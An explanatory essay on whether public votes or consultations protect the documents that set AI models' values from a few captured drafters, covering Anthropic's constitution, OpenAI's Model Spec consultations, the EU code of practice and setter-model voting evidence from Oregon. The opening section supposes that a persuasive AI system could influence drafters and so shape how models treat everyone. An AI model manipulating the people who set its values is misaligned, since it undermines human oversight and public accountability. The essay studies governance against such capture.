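# Whether public ratification neutralizes influence over a few drafters of AI values

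## Who writes the documents that set an AI's values, and what would public approval add?

A value document states how an AI model should behave, including what it should refuse to do, whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict, and how honest it has to be. The two best-known examples are Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec for the models behind ChatGPT. A small number of people draft these documents but billions use AI models, so anyone who influences the drafters, including a persuasive AI system, may influence how the models treat everyone else.

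One reply is that influence over a few drafters matters little if the public has to approve the draft. Critics point out that drafters choose the wording, the defaults and the options, and they expect drafters to get most of what they want anyway. Much depends on what the public can do with a draft and what happens if it votes no.

### From text to behaviour

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes Constitutional AI, the technique behind Anthropic's constitution, as a two-stage process. In the first stage, the model revises its own responses against excerpts from the constitution, and developers train it on the revised versions. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, an AI grader applies the constitution to give feedback on the model's answers. Older methods took that feedback from human raters' preferences.

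In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) says the text of Claude's constitution matters most in creating and grading training data, and less as a set of instructions to the model. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic who helped write the current version, and he was speaking for himself. He added that Claude interprets the document while helping to produce the training data, so an instruction to be ethical ends up meaning, in some sense, whatever Claude takes it to mean. This matters to anyone who might vote on such a text.

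Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call *Claude's Constitution* the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and they want all other guidance and training to agree with it. Anthropic's web version still had that wording in late November 2026. The constitution covers the general-access models but not some specialised ones.

OpenAI ties its text to training more loosely than Anthropic does. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as an interface, not an implementation. Staff train models towards it and test them against it, but no single method teaches all of it. They usually aim for behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models do now. Unlike Anthropic, which writes mainly for Claude, OpenAI writes mainly for human readers.

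### Who holds the pen

The January 2026 constitution has two lead authors, Carlsmith and Amanda Askell. The title page then lists Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky, followed by "several Claude models, and many other contributors". In *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Valentine (2026) introduced Askell in October as the primary author and leader of the team that shapes Claude's character. AI systems already take part in the drafting, though the listing of Claude models does not show that they steered any of it.

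Final approval at Anthropic works much as it does at any private company. Carlsmith called the process "pretty informal" and said that there is an org chart, people discuss, and certain people, whom he did not name, make the final decisions. He thought more formal procedures might become necessary as the decisions grow more consequential. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi asks Anthropic to take a modest step in that direction by promising to at least consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and to say so publicly if it overrides either.

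OpenAI spreads the work more widely. Dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, anyone at the company can comment or propose changes, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves final updates.

Elite targeting means concentrating persuasion or pressure on the few who draft or administer a document. If it succeeds, it produces a captured drafter, whose choices have come to serve whoever influenced them, whether or not the drafter knows it. Even dozens of drafters are easier to target than an electorate. Persuading an electorate means reaching millions of people who have different worries and who hear counterarguments from one another, while persuading a drafting team may take only a few conversations or one well-placed memo. A persuader can also read what drafters have published and fit the argument to the person. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality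 Is Objective’*, a critical article in the Washington Free Beacon, went through published essays in which Carlsmith argues for moral anti-realism, which denies that anything is right or wrong independently of what people think or feel about it. A persuader could use the same essays. There is a strong incentive to try, since a changed sentence may alter the behaviour of every copy of a model. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Nicolas McMullan and Frazier, 2026) calls these documents the "highest-leverage point" of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. However, people who argue about ethics for a living may be hard to persuade.

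### Comment, recommend or bind

Ratification is any later stage at which a wider body reviews a draft, and it can give that body very different amounts of power. Beltoft and colleagues use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which runs from participation that an authority stages for show, through consultation that it is free to ignore, up to shared or full citizen control. They insist that anyone proposing a design say which rung it occupies, but they don't insist on a particular rung.

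Public comment is one of the weaker forms of public participation, because the drafters decide what to do with the objections people send in. OpenAI already works this way. It gathers feedback from forms, published critiques and more deliberate exercises such as its 2025 survey, and it credits public feedback with many changes to the Model Spec.

In deliberation, a smaller body, often chosen by lottery, studies the draft, hears evidence and recommends changes. Its members know far more than the average commenter, though the developer can still decline their advice. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) would make declining more awkward by giving the adopting institution a duty to consider the public's input, respond to it, and then either adopt it or justify departing from it.

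Only a binding vote, by the public or by a legislature, can stop a draft. In a referendum, people can normally accept or reject the text but not change it, while a legislature can usually amend it. Carlsmith would look to elected governments for democratic oversight before any focus group or expert panel. But McMullan and Frazier warn that in the United States, a law dictating what a value document must contain would face First Amendment obstacles.

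As of early December 2026, no leading developer's value document is subject to a binding public vote. Frazier (2026) wrote in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* that developers design their systems around the views of "a handful of employees" and that society has established no democratic process for contesting the result.

### The case for public authorship, and what it says about capture

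That agenda comes from the Working Group on AI Constitutionalism, thirteen scholars and practitioners who include the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Joal Stein of the Collective Intelligence Project. They want a path to democratic governance of value documents, and they warn that because these documents are effective at shaping models, biased actors have reason to capture them or bend them towards political interests. The agenda divides the work into values, process and authority, technical questions, and enforcement. It leaves the leading questions under each heading blank for other researchers to supply, so it does not yet offer a defence against capture.

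Abiri has taken the institutional design further. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri 2026) argues that Anthropic has been transparent about its intentions but has treated a public decision as its own, and that publishing a text does not make its drafters accountable to the people it governs. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri 2024) proposes a remedy in which each jurisdiction would write an AI constitution, and developers would have to train every frontier model operating there on it.

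The process has four steps. First, the government educates the public about AI. Citizens then contribute ideas and concerns through hearings and online consultations. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and stakeholder representatives drafts the text. Finally, the draft goes back to the public for debate, refinement and ratification, perhaps by referendum or by a vote of an elected body. Scholars of constitution-making call this an hourglass because many people take part at the start and end but few in the middle.

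Abiri argues from legitimacy, meaning people's belief that those who hold power over them hold it rightfully. Protecting drafters from influence is a different problem, and the hourglass doesn't fit it well. He wants to shield the drafting group from excessive public scrutiny so that its members can speak candidly and compromise, a serious reason with a long history in the study of constitutions. But elite targeting would happen in the hourglass's narrow middle, and secrecy there would also hide attempts to influence the drafters. His later article asks for public, reviewable materials and proceedings, and warns that public authorship becomes ceremony without them. That openness would expose some attempts at influence, but it is hard to see how drafting could be both fully open and shielded from scrutiny.

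Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a scheme aimed at the drafting monopoly. A council would select three constitutions but would not write any itself. It would choose from a pool that would include texts from AI developers, research organisations, and members of the public who gather at least 100,000 electronic signatures. A captured drafter at one company would then face rival drafts, but people would have a new incentive to buy influence over the council.

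### Two positions on what approval protects

Three terms from the study of voting help state the disagreement. The agenda setter is whoever alone decides which proposals people vote on, as a developer would if it put its own draft to a referendum. The reversion is what applies if voters reject the proposal, which might be last year's version, no document at all, or whatever the developer chooses. The median voter is the person in the middle when voters line up by opinion on a single scale, such as from "the model should refuse anything risky" to "the model should help adults with anything legal". In a majority vote on such a scale, the side that the median voter supports wins.

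On the first position, ratification largely undoes elite targeting. A persuader who has won over five drafters still needs the draft to satisfy people who never heard the persuader's arguments, who disagree among themselves, and some of whom would be glad to find fault with a company. The persuader must then either run the expensive public campaign that elite targeting was meant to avoid, or ask for so little that the public does not mind. Drafters who expect a hostile reading will also remove whatever would get the text rejected, so review changes the draft before any reviewer reads it. A long run of approvals would therefore not prove that review does nothing.

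Abiri cites a related idea from Justin Blount, Zachary Elkins and Tom Ginsburg, who study how countries make constitutions. They write that scholars presume wide participation works like a supermajority rule, making undesirable institutions harder to adopt and protecting people who may end up in the minority. This presumption is about national constitutions, and it needs evidence before we can rely on it much for documents that set an AI's values.

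Carlsmith's talk gives the most favorable example for this side. Suppose Anthropic replaced its long document with an order to do whatever its chief executive says. If the company had to publish the change, people would notice and could protest. He grants that a company might conceal the change, or that the protest might fail. Such a change is also the easiest kind to catch, and a competent persuader would ask for a much smaller one.

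Beltoft and colleagues simulated a related threat, hostile members of the public. In their model, 1,000 citizens propose provisions and a 50-seat committee votes on them. Developers hold half the seats, and citizens chosen by lottery fill the rest. Honest members judge a proposal correctly 85% of the time, and malicious members back a harmful one 95% of the time. Even with 55% of citizens trying to get harmful provisions adopted, those provisions made up no more than a tenth of the text in at least 95% of runs. But the model assumes the developers are honest, and the result depends on them. When at least three quarters of citizens were malicious, the typical committee with no developer seats adopted almost only harmful provisions, while one with 75% developer seats kept nearly all of them out.

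The reverse case, with 25 captured developers and 25 honest citizens, is the relevant one for elite targeting. Under the model's own probabilities, a harmful provision would then get between 27 and 28 votes on average, and it needs only 25 to pass. It would usually pass even if the citizens voted as well as the model allows.

The second position starts from the premise that reviewers judge only the text in front of them. They don't see the options the drafters dropped, and few people will object to the absence of a clause they never imagined. Beltoft and colleagues argue similarly that whoever designs the participation process has already made value-laden choices about who takes part, what triggers a revision and how to resolve disagreement, and that no public has authorised those choices.

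How well a position is worded also affects its influence. Beltoft and colleagues want constitutions to record minority formulations beside the main text, with one body drafting both. They expect minority versions written by a separate body to be worse, which they call "a quiet way of losing an argument". Their remedy suits an honest body, but a captured one would control the wording of both the main text and the minority versions.

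Using AI to process public input can further narrow the range of views that developers consider. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* warns that if a single model turned public input into a single draft, the text, the process and the justifications would all trace back to the lab that built the model.

The document's style also affects what voters are approving. Askell and colleagues mostly prefer cultivating judgment to setting strict rules, and they acknowledge that this makes behaviour somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. When voters approve a request for good judgment, what that request means in practice depends partly on training data the public never sees. OpenAI aims for rules concrete enough that two readers could usually agree whether an answer breaks them, which gives reviewers more to test.

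Defenders of the second position can also accept that drafters anticipate review, but argue that a captured drafter will moderate the text only enough to win the vote. That may require little change if a failed vote would leave a document that most voters dislike, or no rules at all.

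## What have AI developers let the public change so far?

There have been no binding public votes on value documents yet, so there is no example of a captured drafter trying to win one. But developers have consulted the public and described their methods in enough detail to show who made which choice. Participants have mostly supplied reactions and ideas, while staff and their models have chosen the questions, combined the answers and written the resulting text.

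### OpenAI's survey, step by step

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) is the best-documented case. The company compared its Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries and used the disagreements to propose changes. The results were advisory. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English.

Participants judged possible answers to example chatbot requests, which OpenAI had selected, without reading the Spec itself. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, reports that the team took twelve principles from the February 2025 Spec that people could plausibly see as matters of opinion and built synthetic requests around them. The principles included fairness, objectivity, empathy, erotica and targeted political manipulation. Participants could say how a model should discuss universal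 basic income, for example. Nobody asked them who should have final authority over the model, because none of the twelve principles was about the chain of command, which ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers' and developers' above users'.

Models also wrote the four answers to each request. Three represented different opinions about the ideal reply, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the fourth. Each participant ranked the answers for 5 to 20 requests and explained the rankings. Participants who wanted a different kind of answer could say so only in the explanation.

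Participants then rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer on a scale from -10 to 10, and they could add their own. But the team did not show these additions to other participants, so each one was rated only by the person who wrote it. Participants who thought of something OpenAI had missed therefore had no way to win support for it.

To find out where people disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI had a model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same answers according to the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

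The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it looks. OpenAI says earlier training on human preference data had probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the Spec. The ranker may therefore have agreed with participants partly because of that training, rather than because of the Spec's text. However, OpenAI chose requests on which people were likely to disagree, so agreement on ordinary requests could be higher.

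OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed something the automated method missed, which was that participants would want OpenAI's models to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read the responses of millions of people, so a consultation that large would have to rely more on a model to draft the changes.

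In the last step, OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to adopt. They weighed the participants' preferences against product changes already under way, safety policy, and risks that a survey about single conversations can't reveal, such as whether a looser rule would allow mass manipulation. These are good reasons not to simply obey a survey, but a captured reviewer could also use them as a plausible excuse to reject a popular proposal. The study lists four core contributors, so anyone who wanted to influence the proposals would have few people to target.

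OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant, which it acknowledges as a limitation. Going back to them was feasible, since Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of them for a follow-up, along with 297 new participants. The researchers asked this group to rank more answers, but not to judge any wording for the Spec.

That follow-up also shows roughly how much a summary of public opinion leaves out. The team cut the criteria for each request to a short list of at most four, all highly rated and compatible. Scores based on the short lists matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of the pairs of answers, but predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion asked the model to leave out religious commentary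 unless the user wanted it, and another asked for relevant Islamic context. Neither reached the short list. Any organiser has to make cuts like these, so a dishonest one could pass off deliberate omissions as routine. OpenAI did publish the full set of criteria, so outsiders can check what the summary dropped.

### What changed in the Spec

OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications, which fixed ambiguous wording about a principle participants already shared, and changes of principle, which would have altered what the Spec prescribed. It also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the chain of command, so the rules that users can't override were also the hardest for the public to change.

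Two summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe one change that OpenAI adopted, on political content, and two proposals that it rejected. OpenAI may have adopted other changes. OpenAI's 27 October version of the Spec (2025) shows what happened to these three.

| What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision in August 2025 | The Spec in October 2025 |
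|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content written for a broad audience | Adopted as a clarification | Includes the new wording, almost unchanged |
| More political content tailored to particular people | Refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting | Still bans it, under a rule that nobody outside OpenAI can override |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Put off until OpenAI had done more work on safeguards | Still bans it outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts |

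The adopted change was small. The earlier text allowed general persuasive political content. The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, party or politician, provided it does not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. This makes it clearer that a user may ask for a speech in favour of a named candidate, but the ban on targeted manipulation did not change.

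People had asked OpenAI to allow erotica before. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI notes that many users and developers had requested a "grown-up mode" after the first version of the Spec came out in May 2024, and that it was exploring how to provide one. OpenAI and the public broadly agreed on the aim, but the company still decided whether and when to act on it.

OpenAI's refusal to allow political messages tailored to particular individuals is easier to defend. Many participants wanted to allow them, but they were judging one conversation at a time, and the danger comes from millions of such messages. A binding vote might have forced OpenAI to help write them. Drafters who can overrule the public can sometimes protect it, so a refusal isn't necessarily a sign of capture.

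Two other passages in the October 2025 Spec match topics from the study. One extends the guidance on self-harm to indirect expressions of suicidal intent, and the other is an example showing the model may criticise conversion therapy as unscientific. OpenAI does not credit the participants for either passage, so the matches are only weak evidence of public influence.

A year later, OpenAI staff rewrote far more of the Model Spec than the survey had changed. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.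 But he noticed that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. He also objected that the company had removed passages on loving humanity and being curious as though they were matters of style.

OpenAI kept its reasons for refusing tailored political content when it rewrote the Spec. Mowshowitz found the Spec's red-line principles unchanged, including a commitment not to let the models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. OpenAI also prohibits individualised or segmented campaign messages, even if a person reviews them before they go out. That rule is in separate guidance for political campaigns, so participants in a survey about the Spec could not have changed it.

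*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck in the 2026 version. But it asked when it published the finished update, so critics had to persuade OpenAI to reopen a decision it had already made.

### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

Anthropic had already given the public a larger part in the writing. In 2023 it ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Saffron Huang and colleagues described it in a 2024 paper of the same name. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers wrote the first statements as examples. Participants then added more than 1,100 of their own and cast over 38,000 votes.

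Unlike the people in OpenAI's later survey, these participants could vote on one another's ideas, so a proposal that no researcher had thought of could gather support. This limited the drafters' control over the options, but the researchers still had plenty of discretion afterwards. They removed irrelevant statements, decided how much agreement a statement needed, merged similar ones, and rewrote those that remained as instructions that a model could use in training. Participants did not vote on the finished text. Polis had found two groups with different opinions, and the selection method favoured statements that both groups supported. That made the document less divisive, but it also left out the questions on which people most needed a way to settle their differences.

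About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in the one Anthropic had written. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described behaviour to encourage than to avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models scored about the same on language and mathematics tests, and people rated them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's text showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model would refuse. The researchers could therefore train a usable model on a text assembled from public contributions.

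The experiment had much less effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Anthropic chose that principle from a whole document the public had produced.

### Approving clauses and approving documents

Both consultations broke a value document into parts and asked people about single statements or single answers. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, January 2026) suggests that people's approval of the parts can reveal little about whether they would approve of the whole. The study compared two lists of ten principles, both generated by AI from things people had said or chosen.

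The researchers made the first list with Inverse Constitutional AI, an existing method for guessing at principles that would explain which of two answers people preferred. They made the second with their own method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI). Half of its principles came from the reasons people gave for preferring an answer, and half from what people had written about how AI should behave in general. For each half, a model rewrote the comments as principles, software grouped similar ones, and a model summarised each group. The researchers then used their own scoring rules to choose the final principles.

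A group of 101 people recruited online judged the results. Of the 51 who saw both lists in full, 41 preferred the GCAI list for their own use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. The other 50 each rated six individual principles, three from each list. Principles from both lists scored around 4.4 to 4.6 out of 5 for personal agreement, and the only statistically significant difference was on fairness, where the older method's principles did slightly better.

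Part of this contrast may come from the design, since comparing two documents side by side reveals differences that separate ratings can miss. The sample was also small. But the high scores are a reason to be cautious about approving a document clause by clause. Most people will agree with a principle that sounds reasonable, so a captured drafter could leave out an important safeguard and fill the space with uncontroversial advice about clarity.

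People who rated the clauses one at a time had seen almost no difference between the two lists, but the choice of list affected how models behaved. Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They judged that 37% of the answers from the model trained on the older method's list contained harmful or violent suggestions, against 11% for the GCAI model. The researchers classified the answers themselves, and larger models might behave differently.

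This gives ratifiers a reason to ask for a rival document as well as a list of clauses to approve. The researchers call their own list only a candidate, because their scoring rules are "far removed from direct human input" and rank principles that the people concerned have never seen. They want developers to check with those people before training a model on the list.

### The EU's code of practice

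The European Union ran the most formal of these processes when it wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code describes how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act on transparency, copyright and serious risks, and leaves their models' values up to them. It is still a useful comparison because a few people wrote it under heavy lobbying, while many others reviewed their drafts.

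In September 2024 the European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair and vice-chair the groups drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Around 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment during the drafting but could not vote. The AI Office published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, on which EU governments are represented, then assessed the code as adequate. Companies could decide whether to sign it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

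Unlike the developers' consultations, this process had people outside the companies draft the text and gave officials the final check. It also created a new small group of drafters whom others had reason to influence. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor lobbying, complained that AI companies had privileged access to the drafters. The companies could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups were limited to larger meetings where they competed for attention by upvoting questions in an app. The AI Office had announced the workshops at the start and justified them by saying that these companies would have to apply the code. That is a fair reason to consult them, but it doesn't explain why other groups couldn't have had similar meetings.

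Publishing each draft let outsiders see what the drafters had taken out. The third draft moved several risks to fundamental rights, including large-scale discrimination, from the list that companies had to assess to a list they could choose to consider. Civil society groups and some members of the European Parliament protested. Comparing drafts can show some of the dropped options that are missing from the final text, but not the options that the drafters rejected before the first draft or what anyone said to them in a workshop.

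### Who decides what an approved text means?

Even if the public approved every word of a value document, someone would still have to decide what the words mean in training. OpenAI ran into this problem in its survey. Its example is a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Readers could interpret that rule differently and so rank the same answers differently. During internal review, the researchers could ask colleagues what a rule meant. But those colleagues could not judge hundreds of thousands of rankings, so OpenAI relied on a model's interpretation, which could change with a different model.

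OpenAI's tests of whether its models follow the Spec raise the same difficulty. A model grades the answers, and OpenAI gives it a short note for each test explaining what counts as compliance. OpenAI found that these notes made the grading more accurate, though in theory the Spec should be enough by itself. Whoever writes the notes has some power over what the Spec means, and a public vote on the Spec would not cover the notes.

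The clause on political content, which participants helped to clarify, leaves a lot open. In an example in the October 2025 Spec, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. In the answer OpenAI approves, the model declines to tailor its persuasion to him, but gives general arguments for the other candidate and points out information that might interest a parent of young girls. A flat refusal would break the rules. A direct attempt to talk him out of his choice would also break them, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The compromise is sensible, but few voters could have worked it out from a clause about not exploiting people's characteristics.

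OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution, which needs something like case law to deal with situations its authors did not foresee. In most countries with a constitution, judges who did not write it interpret it and publish their reasons, whereas OpenAI both writes and interprets the Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them.

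The 2026 rewrite makes interpretation more important because OpenAI now wants its models to understand what people really want, not just follow instructions word for word. Mowshowitz thinks few people would disagree with the five values, but points out that they often conflict and that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with hard cases. A public vote on the five values would probably pass easily but settle very little.

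A captured drafter could leave an approved text alone and change the grading notes or the training examples. Having the public approve worked examples along with the principles would make that harder. Participants in OpenAI's survey judged actual answers, which are harder to reinterpret than a clause. OpenAI has also released a set of tests based on its Model Spec, which could help outsiders notice if a later model behaves differently. But the company deliberately keeps the number of examples in the Spec small, and training has to settle many cases that no voter will have seen.

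## How far can a captured drafter move the outcome when the public can only accept or reject?

Suppose a developer put its value document to a binding yes-or-no public vote, with no amendments allowed, and then trained its models faithfully on whatever passed. A captured drafter would want to know how far the draft could stray from what most people want before voters rejected it.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies boards and bureaus that alone decide which budget local voters get to vote on, with school budgets in mind. Because no one else can make a proposal, voters can't hold out for a better one. They have to choose between the proposal and the reversion, which is the budget that takes effect if they reject it. If the reversion is bad enough, they will accept far more spending than they would like. Earlier theory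 had expected political competition to push spending towards what the median voter wants.

### The setter model on a scale of 0 to 10

Political scientists call this the setter model. Opinion here could run from 0 (the AI should refuse anything risky) to 10 (it should help adults with anything legal). Each voter has an ideal point on this scale and prefers whichever text is closer to it, in either direction. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004), a review of the field, uses this symmetrical version. Romer and Rosenthal also allow lopsided preferences, in which case the deciding voter may not be the median one.

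Let m be the median voter's ideal, q the reversion and s the drafter's ideal. The drafter wants a more permissive text than the median voter does, so s is above m. We assume for now that everyone votes and that the drafter knows what voters want.

Suppose the reversion q is below the median voter's ideal m, and the drafter proposes a text b that is more permissive than q. Voters whose ideal is above the halfway point, (q + b)/2, are closer to b and vote yes, and those below it vote no. The draft passes if the halfway point is no higher than m, because the median voter and everyone more permissive will then support it (counting a tie as a yes). This condition is equivalent to b ≤ 2m − q, so a draft can pass if it is no further above m than q is below it.

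If the reversion is between m and s, nothing more permissive can pass. Something less permissive could, but the drafter doesn't want it, so the drafter proposes nothing and the reversion stays. If the reversion is even more permissive than the drafter's ideal, the drafter can propose s and win, since the median voter prefers s to the reversion. The outcome is therefore:

- the smaller of s and 2m − q, if q is below m
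- q, if q is between m and s
- s, if q is above s.

With the median voter at 4, the results look like this:

| Drafter's ideal (s) | Reversion (q) | What the drafter does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest) | 1 | Proposes 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | Proposes 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | Proposes 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | Proposes 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 0 | Proposes 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 6 | Proposes nothing | 6 |
| 9 | 10 | Proposes 9 | 9 |

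An honest drafter who shares the median voter's view proposes 4 and gets it. If a persuader moves that drafter's ideal to 9 and the reversion is 1, the outcome moves to 7, so the vote blocks two of the five points the persuader wanted. While the reversion is below the median, lowering it by another point raises the outcome by a point, up to the drafter's ideal.

A yes-or-no vote limits a captured drafter's influence but doesn't eliminate it, and the limit doesn't constrain a persuader with modest aims. For example, a drafter who wants an outcome of 6 gets exactly that when the reversion, the outcome if the public rejects the proposal, is 1.

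Winning the vote is also weak evidence that people like the text. With the text at 7 and the reversion at 1, the median voter is three points from both and gains nothing by voting yes. Romer and Rosenthal give a starker example, in which a highway department asks three voters to pay for a new bridge to replace an old one. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can spend on the new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a sum that all three voters think is too high.

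The drafter can also influence the outcome by proposing nothing, because the public can reject changes but can't propose them. When the reversion is 6, the median voter would prefer to move the text to 4, and a proposal to do so would pass. But only the drafter can make that proposal, and if it doesn't, the text stays at 6.

The voting record also would not show how much the vote had constrained the drafter. Cameron and McCarty point out that if everyone knows everyone else's preferences, no proposal fails, because the proposer proposes only what will pass. In the example with a reversion of 1, the threat of rejection moves the draft from 9 to 7, but an outsider would see only that the draft passed.

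### What happened with Oregon's school budgets

Oregon was a good place to test the setter model because state law fixed each school district's reversion long before the vote. A district could raise a certain amount of property tax without a local vote, but had to win one to spend more. Romer and Rosenthal give the rule for that amount, slightly simplified, as a base that depended on the district's spending in 1916, plus 6% a year. In many districts the base was so low that the reversion was zero.

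If the setter model is right, districts with low reversions should be able to win bigger budgets because their voters have more to lose from a no vote, whereas the reversion would not affect spending if voters got what the median voter wanted.

In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 Oregon school districts that held budget votes in 1971. Voters in 69 of them passed the first proposal. State law let the other districts try again, and 25 passed a budget at the second vote, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. The threat of closure was real, because in some districts a failed vote had closed the schools for several months. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* reported that schools closed nine times between 1976 and September 1987 because voters had refused to fund them.

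Ladha and colleagues estimated that a district needed a reversion of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts just below that threshold proposed budgets about 14% higher than districts just above it, after allowing for income, local tax costs and the number of schoolchildren per family. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 4% to 25%, which is fairly clear evidence of an effect but leaves its size uncertain. The reversion that mattered was the one voters seemed to have in mind, which excluded nearly all state aid.

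Above the threshold, the simple formula predicted less accurately. It implies that proposals should shrink as the reversion rises towards what the median voter wants, but Ladha and colleagues found that they grew slightly. The theory allows either result once turnout is uncertain, so this doesn't refute it. But it suggests that school officials got their extra power mainly from the prospect of closed schools, and much less from a reversion that was merely disappointing.

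Districts that asked for too much also lost votes. Ladha and colleagues calculated that overshooting by $50 per student would cut the expected yes vote from 53.5% to 44.6% in an average district, where the first proposal was about $957.

*Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) found that the characteristics of the median voter and the decisions of school boards and administrators both helped explain how much Oregon districts spent, based on votes from 1981 to 1986. In New York, *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley) found that large districts behaved more like the budget-maximisers of the setter model, while small districts proposed roughly what the median voter wanted. This may be because officials in a small district know their voters personally and have to face them afterwards. An AI developer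 with users all over the world would be more like the large districts.

Oregon then changed the reversion, which allowed a more direct test. In May 1987, voters approved a "safety net" by 56% to 44%, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*. A district that lost a budget vote could keep collecting the amount voters had last approved, so it no longer had to close its schools.

In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal compared votes before the change with votes from 1987 to 1990. They found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion. The drafters and the voting rule had stayed the same, but voters had less to fear from rejecting a budget.

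Romer and Rosenthal had predicted something like this in 1978. They argued that most voters can be better off if officials may spend some money without asking them, and admitted that this looks perverse. On the scale used above, a board that wants to spend as much as possible gets 8 if a no vote means spending nothing. If the board can spend 3 without voter approval, it gets only 5, which is much closer to the 4 the median voter wants.

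The safety net protected districts, but it froze a sum of money while costs rose, so it became a worse fallback each year that voters said no. By September 1987, 37 of Oregon's 304 districts, with about 15% of its public-school pupils, relied on it. After voters in Hillsboro turned down a $2.5 million levy, the district cut 50 teachers and stopped paying for sports. Mathis (1989), in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*, reported that 48 districts were on the safety net by May 1989, and that about 100 districts still had to ask voters for money every year.

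A school budget is also much simpler than a value document, because it is a single number and officials nearly always want it higher. Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, wrote that the theory he had helped create puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. The Oregon results are good evidence that the reversion affects what drafters can win, but we can't use them to estimate how far a captured drafter would move an AI's behaviour.

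### When the drafter doesn't know what will pass

Nearly two in five of the Oregon districts lost their first vote in 1971. Under the simple formula that should never happen, but school officials did not know exactly who would turn out or how much those voters would accept. This uncertainty is the best argument for a yes-or-no vote as a protection, because a drafter who fears losing has a reason to ask for less.

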